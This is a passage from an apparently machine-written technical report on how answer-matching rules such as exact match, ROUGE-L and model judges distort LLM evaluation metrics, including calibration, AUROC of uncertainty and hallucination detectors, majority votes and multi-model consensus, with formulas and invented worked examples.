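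False acceptances matter more on such questions. When 90% of answers are wrong, each 10-point increase in *f* lowers measured overconfidence by 9 points. Chhikara also had models judge their own answers and found that the smaller ones often misclassified them, or tended not to use the "not attempted" label when a response contained no valid answer. GPT-4o-mini did better, with a kappa of 0.82 for agreement with human graders on a small sample.

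### Why random label errors pull AUROC towards 0.5

AUROC compares the confidences of correct answers with those of incorrect answers. It uses only their order, so raising every confidence by 10 points doesn't change it, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. A matching rule that lowers accuracy across the board can still change AUROC, because the rule decides which answers count as correct.

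Let *A* be the true AUROC, *u* the share of "correct" labels that are right, and *v* the share of "incorrect" labels that are right. Assume the rule's errors are unrelated to confidence. If we randomly pick one answer labelled correct and one labelled incorrect, each label can be right or wrong, so there are four possibilities.

| The "correct" answer is really | The "incorrect" answer is really | Probability | Chance that the first has higher confidence |
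|---|---|---|---|
| correct | incorrect | *uv* | *A* |
| correct | correct | *u*(1 − *v*) | 0.5 |
| incorrect | incorrect | (1 − *u*)*v* | 0.5 |
| incorrect | correct | (1 − *u*)(1 − *v*) | 1 − *A* |

In the two middle rows the answers are of the same kind, so it is a coin toss which has the higher confidence. In the last row the labels are the wrong way round. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives the measured AUROC, which simplifies to

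measured AUROC − 0.5 = (*A* − 0.5)(*u* + *v* − 1).

With perfect labels, *u* + *v* − 1 is 1 and the measures don't change. Label errors make *u* + *v* − 1 smaller and move every measure towards 0.5 by the same proportion. On average, the measures stay in the same order as long as *u* + *v* is above 1, but the differences between them shrink, so chance is more likely to reverse them.

The shares *u* and *v* depend on the model's accuracy as well as on the rule. The next table illustrates this, assuming a true AUROC of 0.80 and the strict rule from before (*r* = 30%, *f* = 5%).

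| True accuracy | *u* | *v* | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 95% | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

When a model gets 95% right, most of the answers the matching rule labels incorrect are actually correct. Finding the few real errors then raises an uncertainty measure's score only a little. Someone comparing a weak model with a strong one could easily conclude that the strong model's uncertainty is worse at identifying its errors, even though the true AUROC is the same for both.

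*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula for a rule that flips each label with probability *p*: measured AUROC = *A*(1 − 2*p*) + *p*, where *A* is the AUROC with correct labels. It assumes equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. With *A* = 0.80 and *p* = 10%, it gives 0.74. When 90% of answers are truly correct, the full formula gives 0.65 for the same *A* and *p*, so the simpler formula can greatly understate the harm from label noise.

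### When the rule and the measure depend on the same thing

All this assumes that the rule is equally likely to reject a correct answer whether the model's confidence was high or low, which is often false. In an extreme hypothetical case, a model might answer 100 questions correctly, 60 in a few words and 40 in long sentences, and the rule might reject the 40 long answers. An uncertainty measure that only counts words would then get an AUROC of 1, even though every answer was correct.

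*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) describes how common uncertainty measures can get credit for predicting the mistakes of common matching rules. One popular measure is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Each factor is below 1, so longer answers tend to look more uncertain. Rules based on word overlap also tend to give longer answers lower scores, even when they are correct, because most references are short.

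The measured AUROC is too high if the rule tends to reject correct answers to which the measure assigned low confidence, and too low if it tends to reject those assigned high confidence. The size of the error differs between measures, so it can change their ranking.

Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty measures under seven matching rules, using four question-answering datasets and four open models of about 7 billion parameters. When they changed only the rule, the measures' average ranking over models and datasets changed. Whole-answer probability, perplexity (which averages over tokens to correct for length) and probes moved the most. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is right. It needs labels for training as well as evaluation, so it may learn the rule's biases along with the difference between right and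 wrong answers.

Answer length, used as a baseline, was competitive with the real measures under the rules based on word overlap or text-embedding similarity, but came last under the model judges. The researchers asked the models for a brief but complete sentence, which made answers longer than the references and probably made the problem worse than it would be with one-word answers.

To find out which rules to trust, four people judged each of 450 answers by one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The two automatic judges, a prompted language model and a smaller model trained to check factual consistency, agreed best with people. A version of ROUGE-L that requires all the reference's words to appear in the answer in the same order came next. It works much like containment and ignores the answer's length. The ranking of the measures was also more stable under these three rules. The usual ROUGE-L and the embedding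 scores depended heavily on the cut-off, and some cut-offs gave almost every answer the same label.

Length is only one possible shared cause. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could both make a model less certain and reduce overlap with the reference. When Kim and Kang gave a model a correct answer and asked how likely it was to be right, the model's stated confidence changed with how they had written the answer. If a model is less sure of an unusual but correct alias and exact match rejects that alias, the model's confidence will appear to predict correctness better than it does.

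### How ROUGE flattered hallucination detectors

Researchers also use AUROC to evaluate hallucination detectors, which score how likely each answer is to be false. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested six detectors on two open models and three datasets, first with ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3 and then with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table shows the results for five of the detectors, and for answer length, on Mistral 7B's answers to NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions.

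| Detector | What it looks at | AUROC, ROUGE-L | AUROC, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | how many dimensions the model's internal activations spread over | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | how much the activations differ between sampled answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | how improbable the answer's tokens are on average | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | how widely sampled answers differ in meaning | 0.836 | 0.729 |
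| Length-normalised entropy | how improbable the tokens of sampled answers are on average | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| Answer length | number of tokens | 0.934 | 0.634 |

The best detector changed from eRank to semantic entropy, which had been fourth. Under ROUGE-L, none of them beat counting the tokens.

The paper reports a 45.9% drop for perplexity, which is the difference, 0.268, divided by the lower score. The drop is 31.5% if the difference is divided by the ROUGE-L score instead. Neither percentage is very informative, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. Perplexity's advantage over guessing fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

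Mistral's accuracy was 7.8% under ROUGE-L and 39.0% under the judge. If the judge is right, ROUGE-L rejected at least 80% of the correct answers. It labelled 92.2% of the answers incorrect when only 61.0% were, so at most 66% of its "incorrect" labels were right. Perplexity's AUROC was 0.584 with the judge's labels and 0.852 with ROUGE-L's. If ROUGE-L's errors had been unrelated to confidence, they would have lowered the AUROC to about 0.56, so they must have been strongly related to what the detectors measure.

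Perplexity's AUROC of 0.852 may also depend on scoring the detector in reverse, with low perplexity taken as the sign of a wrong answer. Every AUROC in the paper's tables is at least 0.5, even for detectors that barely work, so the researchers may have chosen each detector's direction to fit the labels. According to the paper, Mistral's perplexity tends to fall as its answers get longer. ROUGE-L rejects long answers, so the answers it rejected would tend to have low perplexity, which is supposed to indicate a correct answer. If the direction was reversed, perplexity used as intended would have done worse than guessing.

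Two further experiments support length as the cause. In the first, the researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, adding length but no information. On NQ-Open, the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and 0.964 after four. In the second, they put five example questions with short answers in the prompt. Without the examples, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on NQ-Open was 24.2% by ROUGE-L and 43.2% by the judge. With them, it was 28.1% and 29.2%. Perplexity's AUROC for Llama, averaged over the three datasets, was then almost identical under the two rules (0.783 and 0.784). For Mistral, which kept writing longer answers, it still differed (0.777 and 0.635).

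ROUGE-L sometimes gives detectors lower scores than the judge does, though. On Llama's answers to TriviaQA without examples, semantic entropy scored 0.769 under ROUGE-L and 0.832 under the judge, and perplexity also scored higher under the judge. The large drops from ROUGE-L to the judge come mainly from Mistral.

Length also carries some real information about whether an answer is correct. Wrong answers tended to be longer by the judge's labels too, and the average length of sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama with examples in the prompt, not far below EigenScore's 0.746. Removing all influence of length from a detector would therefore discard useful information. It would be fairer to test whether the detector beats length alone under a matching rule that doesn't depend on length.

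The evidence for the judge comes from 200 answers that three people labelled. The researchers chose the sample to include many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. The judge's agreement with people on this sample was 0.723, and ROUGE-L's was 0.142. This shows that the judge was usually right when the two disagreed, but the sample makes ROUGE-L look worse than it would on ordinary answers. The sample must also have included some answers on which they agreed, although the paper's appendix implies that it didn't. ROUGE-L and the judge each caught 95.7% of the hallucinations, which would be impossible if they had disagreed on every answer, because they could then never have caught the same one.

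The judge also made many mistakes on this sample. About a quarter of the answers it labelled as hallucinations were correct according to people. AUROC figures based on its labels are probably closer to the truth than those based on ROUGE-L, but they are still inexact.

### Picking a rule to suit a method

A researcher with several defensible rules to choose from can pick the one that makes a favoured method look best. To measure how much this can help a method, Ielanskyi and colleagues ranked 14 uncertainty measures on combinations of models and question-answering datasets. They counted how often each measure came in the top three, first using an average over many judge set-ups and then using whichever rule gave it the best result.

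| Measure | In the top three, average of judges | In the top three, most favourable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Least probable token in the answer | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Probability of the most likely answer | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Answer length | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy, corrected for length | 56.2% | 66.7% |
| Token probabilities weighted by relevance | 6.2% | 6.2% |

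Perplexity could go from ranking poorly to regularly ranking in the top three. The last measure gained nothing, so not every method can benefit. The experiment shows what a researcher could do but is no evidence that anyone has done it. But a careless choice can have the same effect as a dishonest one, because a researcher who tries two rules and keeps the one that gives "sensible" results will tend to keep the one that favours the new method.

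Some of the disagreement between rules came from software. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of words, and BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts shared runs of up to four words. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that a widely used implementation returns zero for ROUGE-2 if either answer has fewer than two words, and zero for BLEU if either has fewer than four. Most references in these datasets have one or two words, so a model that answers "Paris" when the reference is "Paris" gets zero on both.

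Their remedy for question answering is to use several judges with different models and prompts, compute the AUROC separately for each, and average the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of a measure's AUROC was as high as 0.04, about as large as many differences between measures. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. The judge calls for the whole study cost about $40, so using several judges is affordable.

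Averaging removes only the error that varies from judge to judge. If all the judges accept a confident, well-written wrong answer, averaging doesn't correct the mistake. The researchers also suggest tasks that a program can check exactly, such as code with unit tests. These avoid the matching problem, but the measures ranked differently on them, so they can't show which measure is best for trivia questions.

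### The best measures lose the most

All these comparisons except the human samples use one automatic rule to check another. Ilia and Aziz instead had people judge 100 answers from each of four small models on each of three question sets: trivia, ambiguous search questions and unambiguous search questions. They then ranked seven uncertainty measures by AUROC, first with the human labels and then with each automatic rule.

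They grouped the rules by F1, which here measures how well a rule's verdicts matched the human ones (not token F1). A good rule scored above 0.7, a medium one between 0.3 and 0.7, and a poor one below 0.3. The table averages the AUROC changes they report for each combination. The medium row covers eleven combinations because no rule scored in the medium range on the twelfth.

| Rule | Truly best measure | Truly fourth | Truly worst |
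|---|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Medium | −0.09 | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| Poor | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.12 |

Errors unrelated to confidence would also lower the best measure's score the most, since they pull scores towards 0.5 and its score is the furthest above that. But they would not raise the worst measure's score, which was already close to 0.5 and nearly always above it. The gains in the last column therefore suggest that the rule and the measure share some errors.

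Poor matching rules can make the worst measure look like one of the best, as they did for Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the trivia questions. By human labels, the best measure was the share of sampled answers that don't contradict the model's answer, with an AUROC of 0.82. The worst was plain entropy, which treats every differently worded answer as different, at 0.67. Under the poor rules, entropy averaged 0.96 and came first or close to it, while the measure that was best by human labels averaged sixth place out of seven. A likely reason is that short answers often come out identical when a model answers the same question several times. Entropy is then low, which indicates certainty, and a strict string rule is also more likely to accept a short answer.

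In four of the twelve combinations, though, the best measure's AUROC rose under poor rules. Chance also contributes to the pattern, because the measure that ranks first on 100 answers is partly lucky, and some of that luck disappears when the labels change. With 70 correct and 30 incorrect answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% margin of roughly ±0.09, and many differences between measures ranked next to each other are smaller than that. Still, Ilia and Aziz found similar patterns when they resampled the questions and when they used a second annotator's labels, where available.

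Nobody knows how many published rankings would change under human labels, because few of the papers surveyed by Ilia and Aziz checked their automatic rule against human judgments. Ilia and Aziz couldn't identify the rule in seven of the papers. Among papers that used ROUGE scores, the cut-offs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so two papers that both used ROUGE could label the same answer differently.

### Why agreement with people isn't enough

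Santilli and colleagues recommend using a model judge where possible, after checking it against human annotators on the new task. This advice is sound but incomplete. Judges performed best in their study, and in the table above the good rules did much less damage than the others. But Ilia and Aziz found that rules with nearly the same F1 could produce quite different rankings of the uncertainty measures, even when their F1 scores were between 0.8 and 0.9.

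In an invented example, a model gives 60 correct and 40 incorrect answers, and an uncertainty measure separates them perfectly, so the true AUROC is 1. Two judges each wrongly reject 6 of the correct answers and make no other mistakes, so each agrees with people on 94 of the 100 answers.

- The first judge rejects the 6 correct answers with the lowest confidence. These still rank above all 40 incorrect answers and below the other 54 correct ones, so the measured AUROC stays at 1.
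- The second judge rejects the 6 correct answers with the highest confidence. All 54 remaining "correct" answers now rank below these 6, and the measured AUROC drops to 0.87.

If the second judge's 6 errors were random, the result would be about 0.93. An agreement figure can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't account for confidence.

This matters for how researchers usually validate a judge. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a check that was fairly careful by the usual standards. The researchers compared their judge, Llama 3 70B, with people on 100 answers and found less than 6% disagreement. A second judge gave identical scores in 93 of 100 cases. Both results suggest that the judge is accurate, but they don't show whether its few errors fell on answers in which the model being evaluated was unusually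 confident.

Ilia and Aziz found such differences between real judges. On Llama 3.1 8B's trivia answers, their three best rules were GPT-5.4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B judging its own answers, and ROUGE-L with a very low cut-off of 0.1. ROUGE-L seemed to penalise Llama's stated confidence more than the two language-model judges did. GPT-5.4-mini seemed to penalise whole-answer probability more than ROUGE-L did, and no single rule was the fairest to every measure.

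The risk is greatest when the judge and the measure use the same model. Santilli and colleagues warn that the two are then likely to make correlated errors. A model that states high confidence in a false answer may also accept that answer as the judge. The answer then counts as a confident success, which hides overconfidence and raises AUROC. Using a judge from another model family should reduce the problem.

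The better check is to compute each measure's AUROC twice on the same human-labelled answers, once with the human labels and once with the judge's, and compare the values and the ranking of the measures. Ilia and Aziz recommend doing this for each new combination of task, model and measures, since a judge that worked in one published study may fail in another. A sample of 100 answers would easily reveal a drop as large as the one in their results, where poor rules lowered the best measure's AUROC from 0.79 to 0.42 on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to ambiguous questions. It would be too small to show whether a new detector with an AUROC 0.02 higher than the old one's is really better.

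## What the rule does to agreement, majority votes and consensus

Accuracy, calibration and AUROC depend on comparing answers with references, while majority votes and measures of agreement depend on comparing answers with each other, which is harder. Scoring ten answers against a reference takes ten verdicts, but comparing them with each other takes 45, some of which may contradict others.

### Verdicts on pairs don't always make groups

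The olympiad judge prompt in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* tolerates small numerical differences. Suppose a rule of this kind accepts any difference of up to 0.05. Then 6.65 matches 6.70, and 6.70 matches 6.75, but 6.65 doesn't match 6.75. If the reference answer is 6.70, all three pass, so the mismatch doesn't matter. In a vote without a reference, someone has to decide whether to count them as one answer, two or three.

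Percentages make the problem worse. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) describes a rule that treats *x*, *x*/100 and 100*x* as the same number, so that 0.45 agrees with 45%. The rule also matches 50 with both 0.5 and 5,000, although those two differ by a factor of 10,000. The method uses this rule only to compare sampled answers and decide how to proceed. It scores the final answer separately against the benchmark's references.

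A vague answer can also match two answers that contradict each other. If a rule counts two answers as matching whenever either implies the other, "1960" matches both "July 4, 1960" and "March 1960".

Semantic entropy usually groups sampled answers with a stricter test called two-way entailment. One answer entails another if anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. A language model checks both directions in the context of the question, and two answers go in the same group only if each entails the other. "July 4, 1960" entails "1960", but "1960" does not entail the full date, so the two answers go in separate groups.

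In an invented sample of ten answers, four are "July 4, 1960", four are "1960" and two are "March 1960". The two-way test sorts them into three groups with an entropy of 1.52 bits, which suggests that the model is unsure. A rule that accepts a match in either direction and joins all linked answers puts all ten in one group with an entropy of zero, which suggests that the model is completely certain.

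In logic, two-way entailment is transitive, so a perfect checker would sort answers into separate groups, and contradictory verdicts come only from the checker's mistakes. But verdicts based on a numerical tolerance can fail to form such groups even when the program applies the tolerance perfectly.

### The same answers, grouped six ways

Another invented sample has eleven answers: 6.65, 6.70 and 6.75 twice each, and 7.20 five times. The tolerance is again 0.05.

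| Way of grouping | Votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Join all answers linked by a chain of matches | 6.65, 6.70 and 6.75 together: 6; 7.20: 5 | about 6.7 |
| Require every pair in a group to match | 6.65 and 6.70: 4; 6.75: 2; 7.20: 5 | 7.20 |
| Compare each answer with the first member of each group, when 6.70 came first | 6.65, 6.70 and 6.75 together: 6; 7.20: 5 | about 6.7 |
| The same, when 6.65 came first | 6.65 and 6.70: 4; 6.75: 2; 7.20: 5 | 7.20 |
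| Round to one decimal place, then match exactly | 6.7: 4; 6.8: 2; 7.2: 5 | 7.20 |
| Form no groups, and count how many answers each one matches, itself included | 6.70: 6; 7.20: 5; 6.65 and 6.75: 4 each | 6.70 |

Semantic entropy is usually computed by comparing each answer with the first member of each group, since this needs far fewer calls to the checker than comparing every pair. The groups can depend on the order in which the model produced the answers. Rounding always gives clean groups but puts arbitrary borders between them. For example, rounding to one decimal place separates 6.74 from 6.76 but groups 6.66 with 6.74.

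None of these methods is always right. If the true value is 7.20, joining chains turns six scattered mistakes into a majority. But if the true value is 6.70 and the other two values differ from it only by rounding, requiring every pair to match splits a correct majority.

For *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) built a training set of graduate-level problems that had no known answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, solved each problem eight times and then judged whether each pair of answers matched. Sometimes it matched one answer with a second and the second with a third, but not the first with the third. To handle these inconsistencies, the researchers kept a match only if enough of the other six answers were consistent with it, using a threshold of 0.6. They then grouped the answers that were still linked and accepted a group's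 answer as the reference if the group contained at least five of the eight.

This repair is cautious, and the five-vote minimum discards problems with small groups. But the groups become the answer key for 248,748 problems. If the judge wrongly merged two different answers to a problem, every model trained on it will be rewarded according to that mistake.

Another approach gives all the answers to one model at once. The prompt in *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) lists kinds of equivalence, such as between 0.75 and "three quarters", and tells the model to return only the most frequent answer. The model gives no verdicts on pairs of answers, so it can't give contradictory ones, but nobody can check how it grouped or counted the answers.

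*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) pools answers from several models and largely avoids the difficulty of matching answers by using only multiple-choice and mathematics tasks, where a program can compare the final answers. It uses the same comparison to score answers against the references, which is consistent but means that a mistake in the comparison affects both the grouping of answers and the correctness labels.

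Even people group the same answers differently. For *ProtoQA* (2020), a dataset of common-sense questions with many acceptable answers, two experts separately grouped 100 answers to each question. Their groupings averaged 83 on a similarity scale where 100 means identical. The experts then agreed on a final version with groups about as broad as those in the training data, so the breadth of the groups was partly a choice.

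### A vote that flips

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, and the correct answer is the FBI. The model answers "FBI" three times, "Federal Bureau of Investigation" three times and "CIA" four times.

| | Exact match | Alias list |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | CIA, with 4 votes | FBI, with 6 votes |
| Share of votes for the winner | 40% | 60% |
| Pairs of answers that agree, out of 45 | 12 | 21 |

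A rival answer wins under exact match but loses under an alias list whenever it has more votes than any single wording of the right answer but fewer than all those wordings combined. In this invented example, the rival has four votes, the most common wording of the right answer has three, and all its wordings together have six.

The wording of the wrong answers matters too. If two of the four CIA answers had said "Central Intelligence Agency", the two names for the FBI would have tied for first under exact match, and the vote would have picked the right answer by luck. A strict rule does the most harm when the right answer has several common forms and the most popular wrong answer has only one.

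Votes for the same mathematical answer can be split in the same way. Aggarwal and colleagues give the example of −4*n*i and −4i*n*, which a symbolic checker failed to match because the symbols were in a different order. A majority vote using that checker would count them as different answers.

A rule can also be too loose for this vote. A rule that compares text embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) might group the FBI with the CIA because both are American agencies that do similar work. All ten answers would then form one group, and the vote would look unanimous without showing which agency the model had chosen.

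Smaller choices matter when votes are close. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* gives no vote to a response whose answer the program can't extract, and breaks exact ties in favour of the answer that appeared first. Extraction failed for only 0.25% of the initial responses, so excluding them hardly matters there.

### Strict rules hide agreement and loose rules create shared mistakes

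The formula for measured accuracy also works for agreement. Let *t* be the share of answer pairs that truly agree. If *r* and *f* now describe the rule's errors on pairs of answers, then

measured agreement = *t*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *t*)*f*.

As with accuracy, false acceptances distort measured agreement most when true agreement is low. Agreement between wrong answers is usually low because there are many ways to be wrong. The next table uses invented rates for two models that give the same answer whenever both are right, but make the same mistake only 10% of the time when both are wrong.

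| Rule | Measured agreement when both are right (true value 100%) | Measured agreement when both are wrong (true value 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: *r* = 40%, *f* = 0% | 60% | 6% |
| Loose: *r* = 5%, *f* = 15% | 95% | 23% |

The loose rule looks excellent on correct answers, but it more than doubles the apparent rate of shared mistakes. An evaluator who tests a rule mainly on correct answers could easily miss this increase.

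How much agreement a strict rule misses depends on the answers. *Answer Consolidation* (2022) examined 100 pairs of sentences that people had placed in the same group. String comparison could have identified 56% of them, which puts *r* at about 44% for these pairs. Another 30% required an understanding of meaning or common sense. Annotators marked 2.6% of sentences as hard to place, and these turned out to contain more than one answer.

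A loose rule based on text embeddings can count different answers as matches. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined an earlier study in which models gave very similar answers to open-ended questions. They found that between 20% and 32% of pairs of different answers passed that study's similarity threshold. Some of the convergence remained under the stricter analysis, so the original finding was probably too large but not wholly wrong.

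### One-word answers from 105 models

Parikh avoids embeddings by making the answers so short that exact match is nearly enough. In the October 2026 version of the study, 105 models responded to 96 prompts to name something, such as a tree, a painter or a virtue, in one word. Each model normally answered each prompt eight times. No answer was more correct than the others, so the experiment measures agreement but not accuracy.

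A model's score is the average surprisal of its answers. An answer's surprisal is −log₂ of the share of the other models' answers that match it, with a small correction for answers no other model gave. One extra bit means the model's answers are half as common among the others. The models often gave the same answer, with "oak" making up 95% of all answers to the tree question and "serendipity" 46% of the answers to "Pick a word".

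The program does the usual cleaning for exact match, then keeps only the last word of each reply and merges plurals with singulars. It also applies a table of variants, so that "t-rex" equals "tyrannosaurus". On the 31 prompts from earlier versions of the study, the model ranking with the new table correlated at 0.999 with the ranking under the previous scoring. The alias list makes almost no difference here because few of the answers have aliases, though it can change a vote involving the FBI.

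Changing to longer answers made a much bigger difference. In a pilot, Parikh used text embeddings to measure how far apart the models' free-form answers were, and Baidu's Ernie 4.5 was the clearest outlier because of its verbosity and formatting. But when it had to answer in one word, it scored 1.38 bits, in the more conformist half of the models, and never gave an answer that no other model gave.

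Parikh then asked the questions again without the one-word instruction and took the first definite answer in each reply. The table compares how common a few answers were.

| Answer | One-word replies | Free replies |
|---|---|---|
| oak | 94% | 95% |
| rose | 93% | 85% |
| apple | 83% | 84% |
| blue | 81% | 77% |

The favourite answers also appear in free replies, so the one-word instruction didn't create them. The ranking of the models by distinctiveness is less stable, with a rank correlation of 0.58 between free replies and one-word answers. Some of the shortfall from 1 must be noise, but noise is unlikely to explain all of it, because the rankings from two random halves of the one-word categories typically had a correlation of 0.87.

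Names are an exception even for the favourites. Picasso was the painter in 59% of the one-word replies, whereas Vincent van Gogh was the most common choice in the free replies. Van Gogh's name takes at least two words, so the one-word instruction favours painters known by a single name. This comparison isn't a pure test of the matching rule, because it changes the question as well as how the answer is read. But restricting the format to make matching easier is likely to have this kind of side effect.

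The wording of the question can change agreement more than any alias table would. When asked for a gemstone, the models answered "diamond" 30% of the time. In a rerun with 44 of the models, asking for "a precious stone" raised that to 88%.

### A formula for consensus, and what the rule puts into it

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) studies agreement as a sign of correctness. The models on a panel solve a problem independently, and the panel's answer is the one with the most votes. Liu uses three measured quantities and the number of models to predict how often the panel is right and how often all its members give the same wrong answer.

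| Input | How Liu measures it | Comparison it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, accuracy | average share of questions a model gets right | answers with references |
| ρ, error correlation | average correlation between two models' errors | answers with references |
| *s*, shared-misconception rate | share of wrong answers in the most common wrong group | answers with references, then wrong answers with each other |
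| *M*, panel size | number of models | none |

In the model, each problem has its own chance *p* that a panel member solves it. Across problems, *p* varies around the average *a*, following a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The higher ρ is, the more the problems split into ones that nearly every member solves and ones that nearly every member fails. A member that fails gives one particular popular mistake with probability *s*, and otherwise a mistake that no other member gives. The right answer wins if it gets at least as many votes as the popular mistake.

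For four models, let *k* = 1/ρ − 1 and *b* = (1 − *a*)*k*. The probability that all four are wrong is

*b*(*b* + 1)(*b* + 2)(*b* + 3) / [*k*(*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)(*k* + 3)],

and the probability that all four give the same wrong answer is *s*⁴ times that. Liu calls the second figure the shared-error floor, because nobody can detect these errors by looking for disagreement.

With *a* = 80% and ρ = 0.5, for example, all four models are wrong on 7.0% of problems, compared with 0.16% if their errors were independent. The floor is 0.44% if *s* is 0.5. A looser grouping rule that raises *s* to 0.7 raises the floor to 1.7%, nearly four times as high, although no model has changed its answer. The floor is very sensitive to how an evaluator groups wrong answers because it depends on the fourth power of *s*.

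The rule can also raise or lower ρ. If it rejects correct answers at random, it adds unrelated errors and makes the models look more independent. If the reference answer has an unusual form, the rule may reject every model's correct answer to that question, which makes the models look more alike.

Liu tested the predictions on seven benchmarks, using a version of the formula that allows for several popular mistakes. On average, the predictions were off by 2.8 percentage points for the panel's accuracy and 0.9 points for the floor. This is good evidence for the formula but not for the matching rule, because the rule's errors affect both the measured inputs and the measured results.

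### Six shared errors, examined

On GPQA, the set of graduate science questions, the four models agreed on an answer that the rule marked wrong for 6 of 198 questions. Liu looked at all six and found that two were correct. In one of those two, the models had written "1, 2, and 4" where the reference answer was "1, 2, 4".

At least one more case is debatable. All four models gave an enthalpy of formation of 1,900 kJ per mole, while the reference answer was 11.44 kJ per gram. Liu calls this the same quantity on a different basis but counts it as a genuine shared error. A chemist who knew the compound's molar mass could reasonably accept the answer, unless the question asked for a value per gram. In another case, the models identified the right compound but left out details of its three-dimensional structure, so whether they were right depends on how much detail the evaluator requires.

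These few cases greatly affect how trustworthy agreement looks. Liu reports that the panel was right on 76.9% of the GPQA questions on which it was unanimous. Since six of its unanimous answers were marked wrong, it was unanimous on only 26 questions. Accepting the two misgraded answers raises its accuracy on these questions to 85%, and also accepting the enthalpy answer raises it to 88%.

It is surprising that four strong models all agreed on only 26 of 198 questions if they were choosing among four options. The paper describes GPQA as graded by option letter, but the cases it discusses have free-text answers. Accuracy is also oddly low. A majority vote over Qwen3-235B's answers scored 33.3%, whereas Aggarwal and colleagues report 74.3% for the same model on GPQA-Diamond. Different settings may explain part of the gap. A strict matching rule applied to free text would produce this pattern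 of low accuracy and answers marked wrong that seldom match each other.

Liu's figures only partly support the paper's conclusion that shared errors are close to zero in mathematics and more common in science. The floor is 0.4% on MATH-500 and zero on the AIME competition problems, but it is 4.0% on OlympiadBench, also a mathematics set, which is higher than the 3.0% on GPQA, a science set. OlympiadBench has 674 problems, so 4.0% is about 27 unanimous errors. The case study doesn't cover these, and some may also be correct answers in a different form.

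### Multiple choice removes the matching problem and restricts the mistakes

With multiple choice, two models agree if they choose the same letter, but they can only give wrong answers that are among the options. Two models that would have calculated 3.2 and 5.8 may both pick 4.0 because it is the nearest option. A mistake they would have shared is not recorded if it isn't one of the options.

Models agree by accident more often when a question has fewer options. If two models that were both wrong chose at random among the wrong answers, they would pick the same one one time in nine with ten options, one time in three with four options, and every time on a yes/no question. Rates of shared error therefore can't be compared directly between formats with different numbers of options.

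The models in Liu's panel all chose the same wrong answer on 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions. Liu attributes this to the ten-option format forcing wrong answers to coincide, but that can't be the whole explanation. Four wrong models choosing at random among nine wrong options would all agree only once in 729 times, so some wrong options must be much more tempting than others, or some entries in the answer key must be wrong. The simple formula, which assumes a single popular mistake, predicted a rate of 41.1%. Allowing several popular mistakes lowered the prediction to 15.5%.

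The options also give models hints, as the comparison with answer matching showed. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from mathematics and engineering questions, Qwen3-235B's score fell from 69.3% to 55.6%. In one example, the model had worked backwards from the options, and without them it made false assumptions and got the answer wrong. Models may therefore agree on multiple-choice questions partly because they see the same hints, and they could agree less if they had to produce their own answers.

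### "Models agree, so they are probably right"

This conclusion holds up well on tasks where it is usually clear whether two answers match. AIME answers are whole numbers, and on the two AIME sets Liu's panel was right every time it was unanimous, though each set has only 30 problems. Liu also ran the test on programs, counting two as the same if they gave identical outputs for a shared set of inputs. Programs in unanimous groups passed the held-out tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when the panel was split.

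A model's agreement with itself gives similar evidence. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* cuts off a model's reasoning after three quarters of its length and has the model finish it again. On AIME 2025, scored by exact match, the five models repeated correct answers 70% to 96% of the time, depending on the model, and wrong answers 26% to 62% of the time.

It is less certain how much confidence a given level of agreement deserves when answers are free text. In principle, a stricter rule makes unanimity rarer but more convincing when it occurs. Testing this directly would require grouping one set of long answers under several rules and comparing how often the unanimous answers are right. The six GPQA cases are the closest this report has to such a test, and they are too few to give a reliable figure.

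The argument also requires models to answer independently. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had teams of models estimate quantities that nobody could look up. They averaged the estimates on a logarithmic scale, so they didn't need a rule for matching answers. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of estimates within a team by 93%, but the error shared by a model's answers to a question fell by only about 1%.

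Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, looked at medical questions for which the most common initial answer was wrong but at least one model had given the right one. After open discussion, the committee reported that wrong answer 73% of the time.

### "Models share errors"

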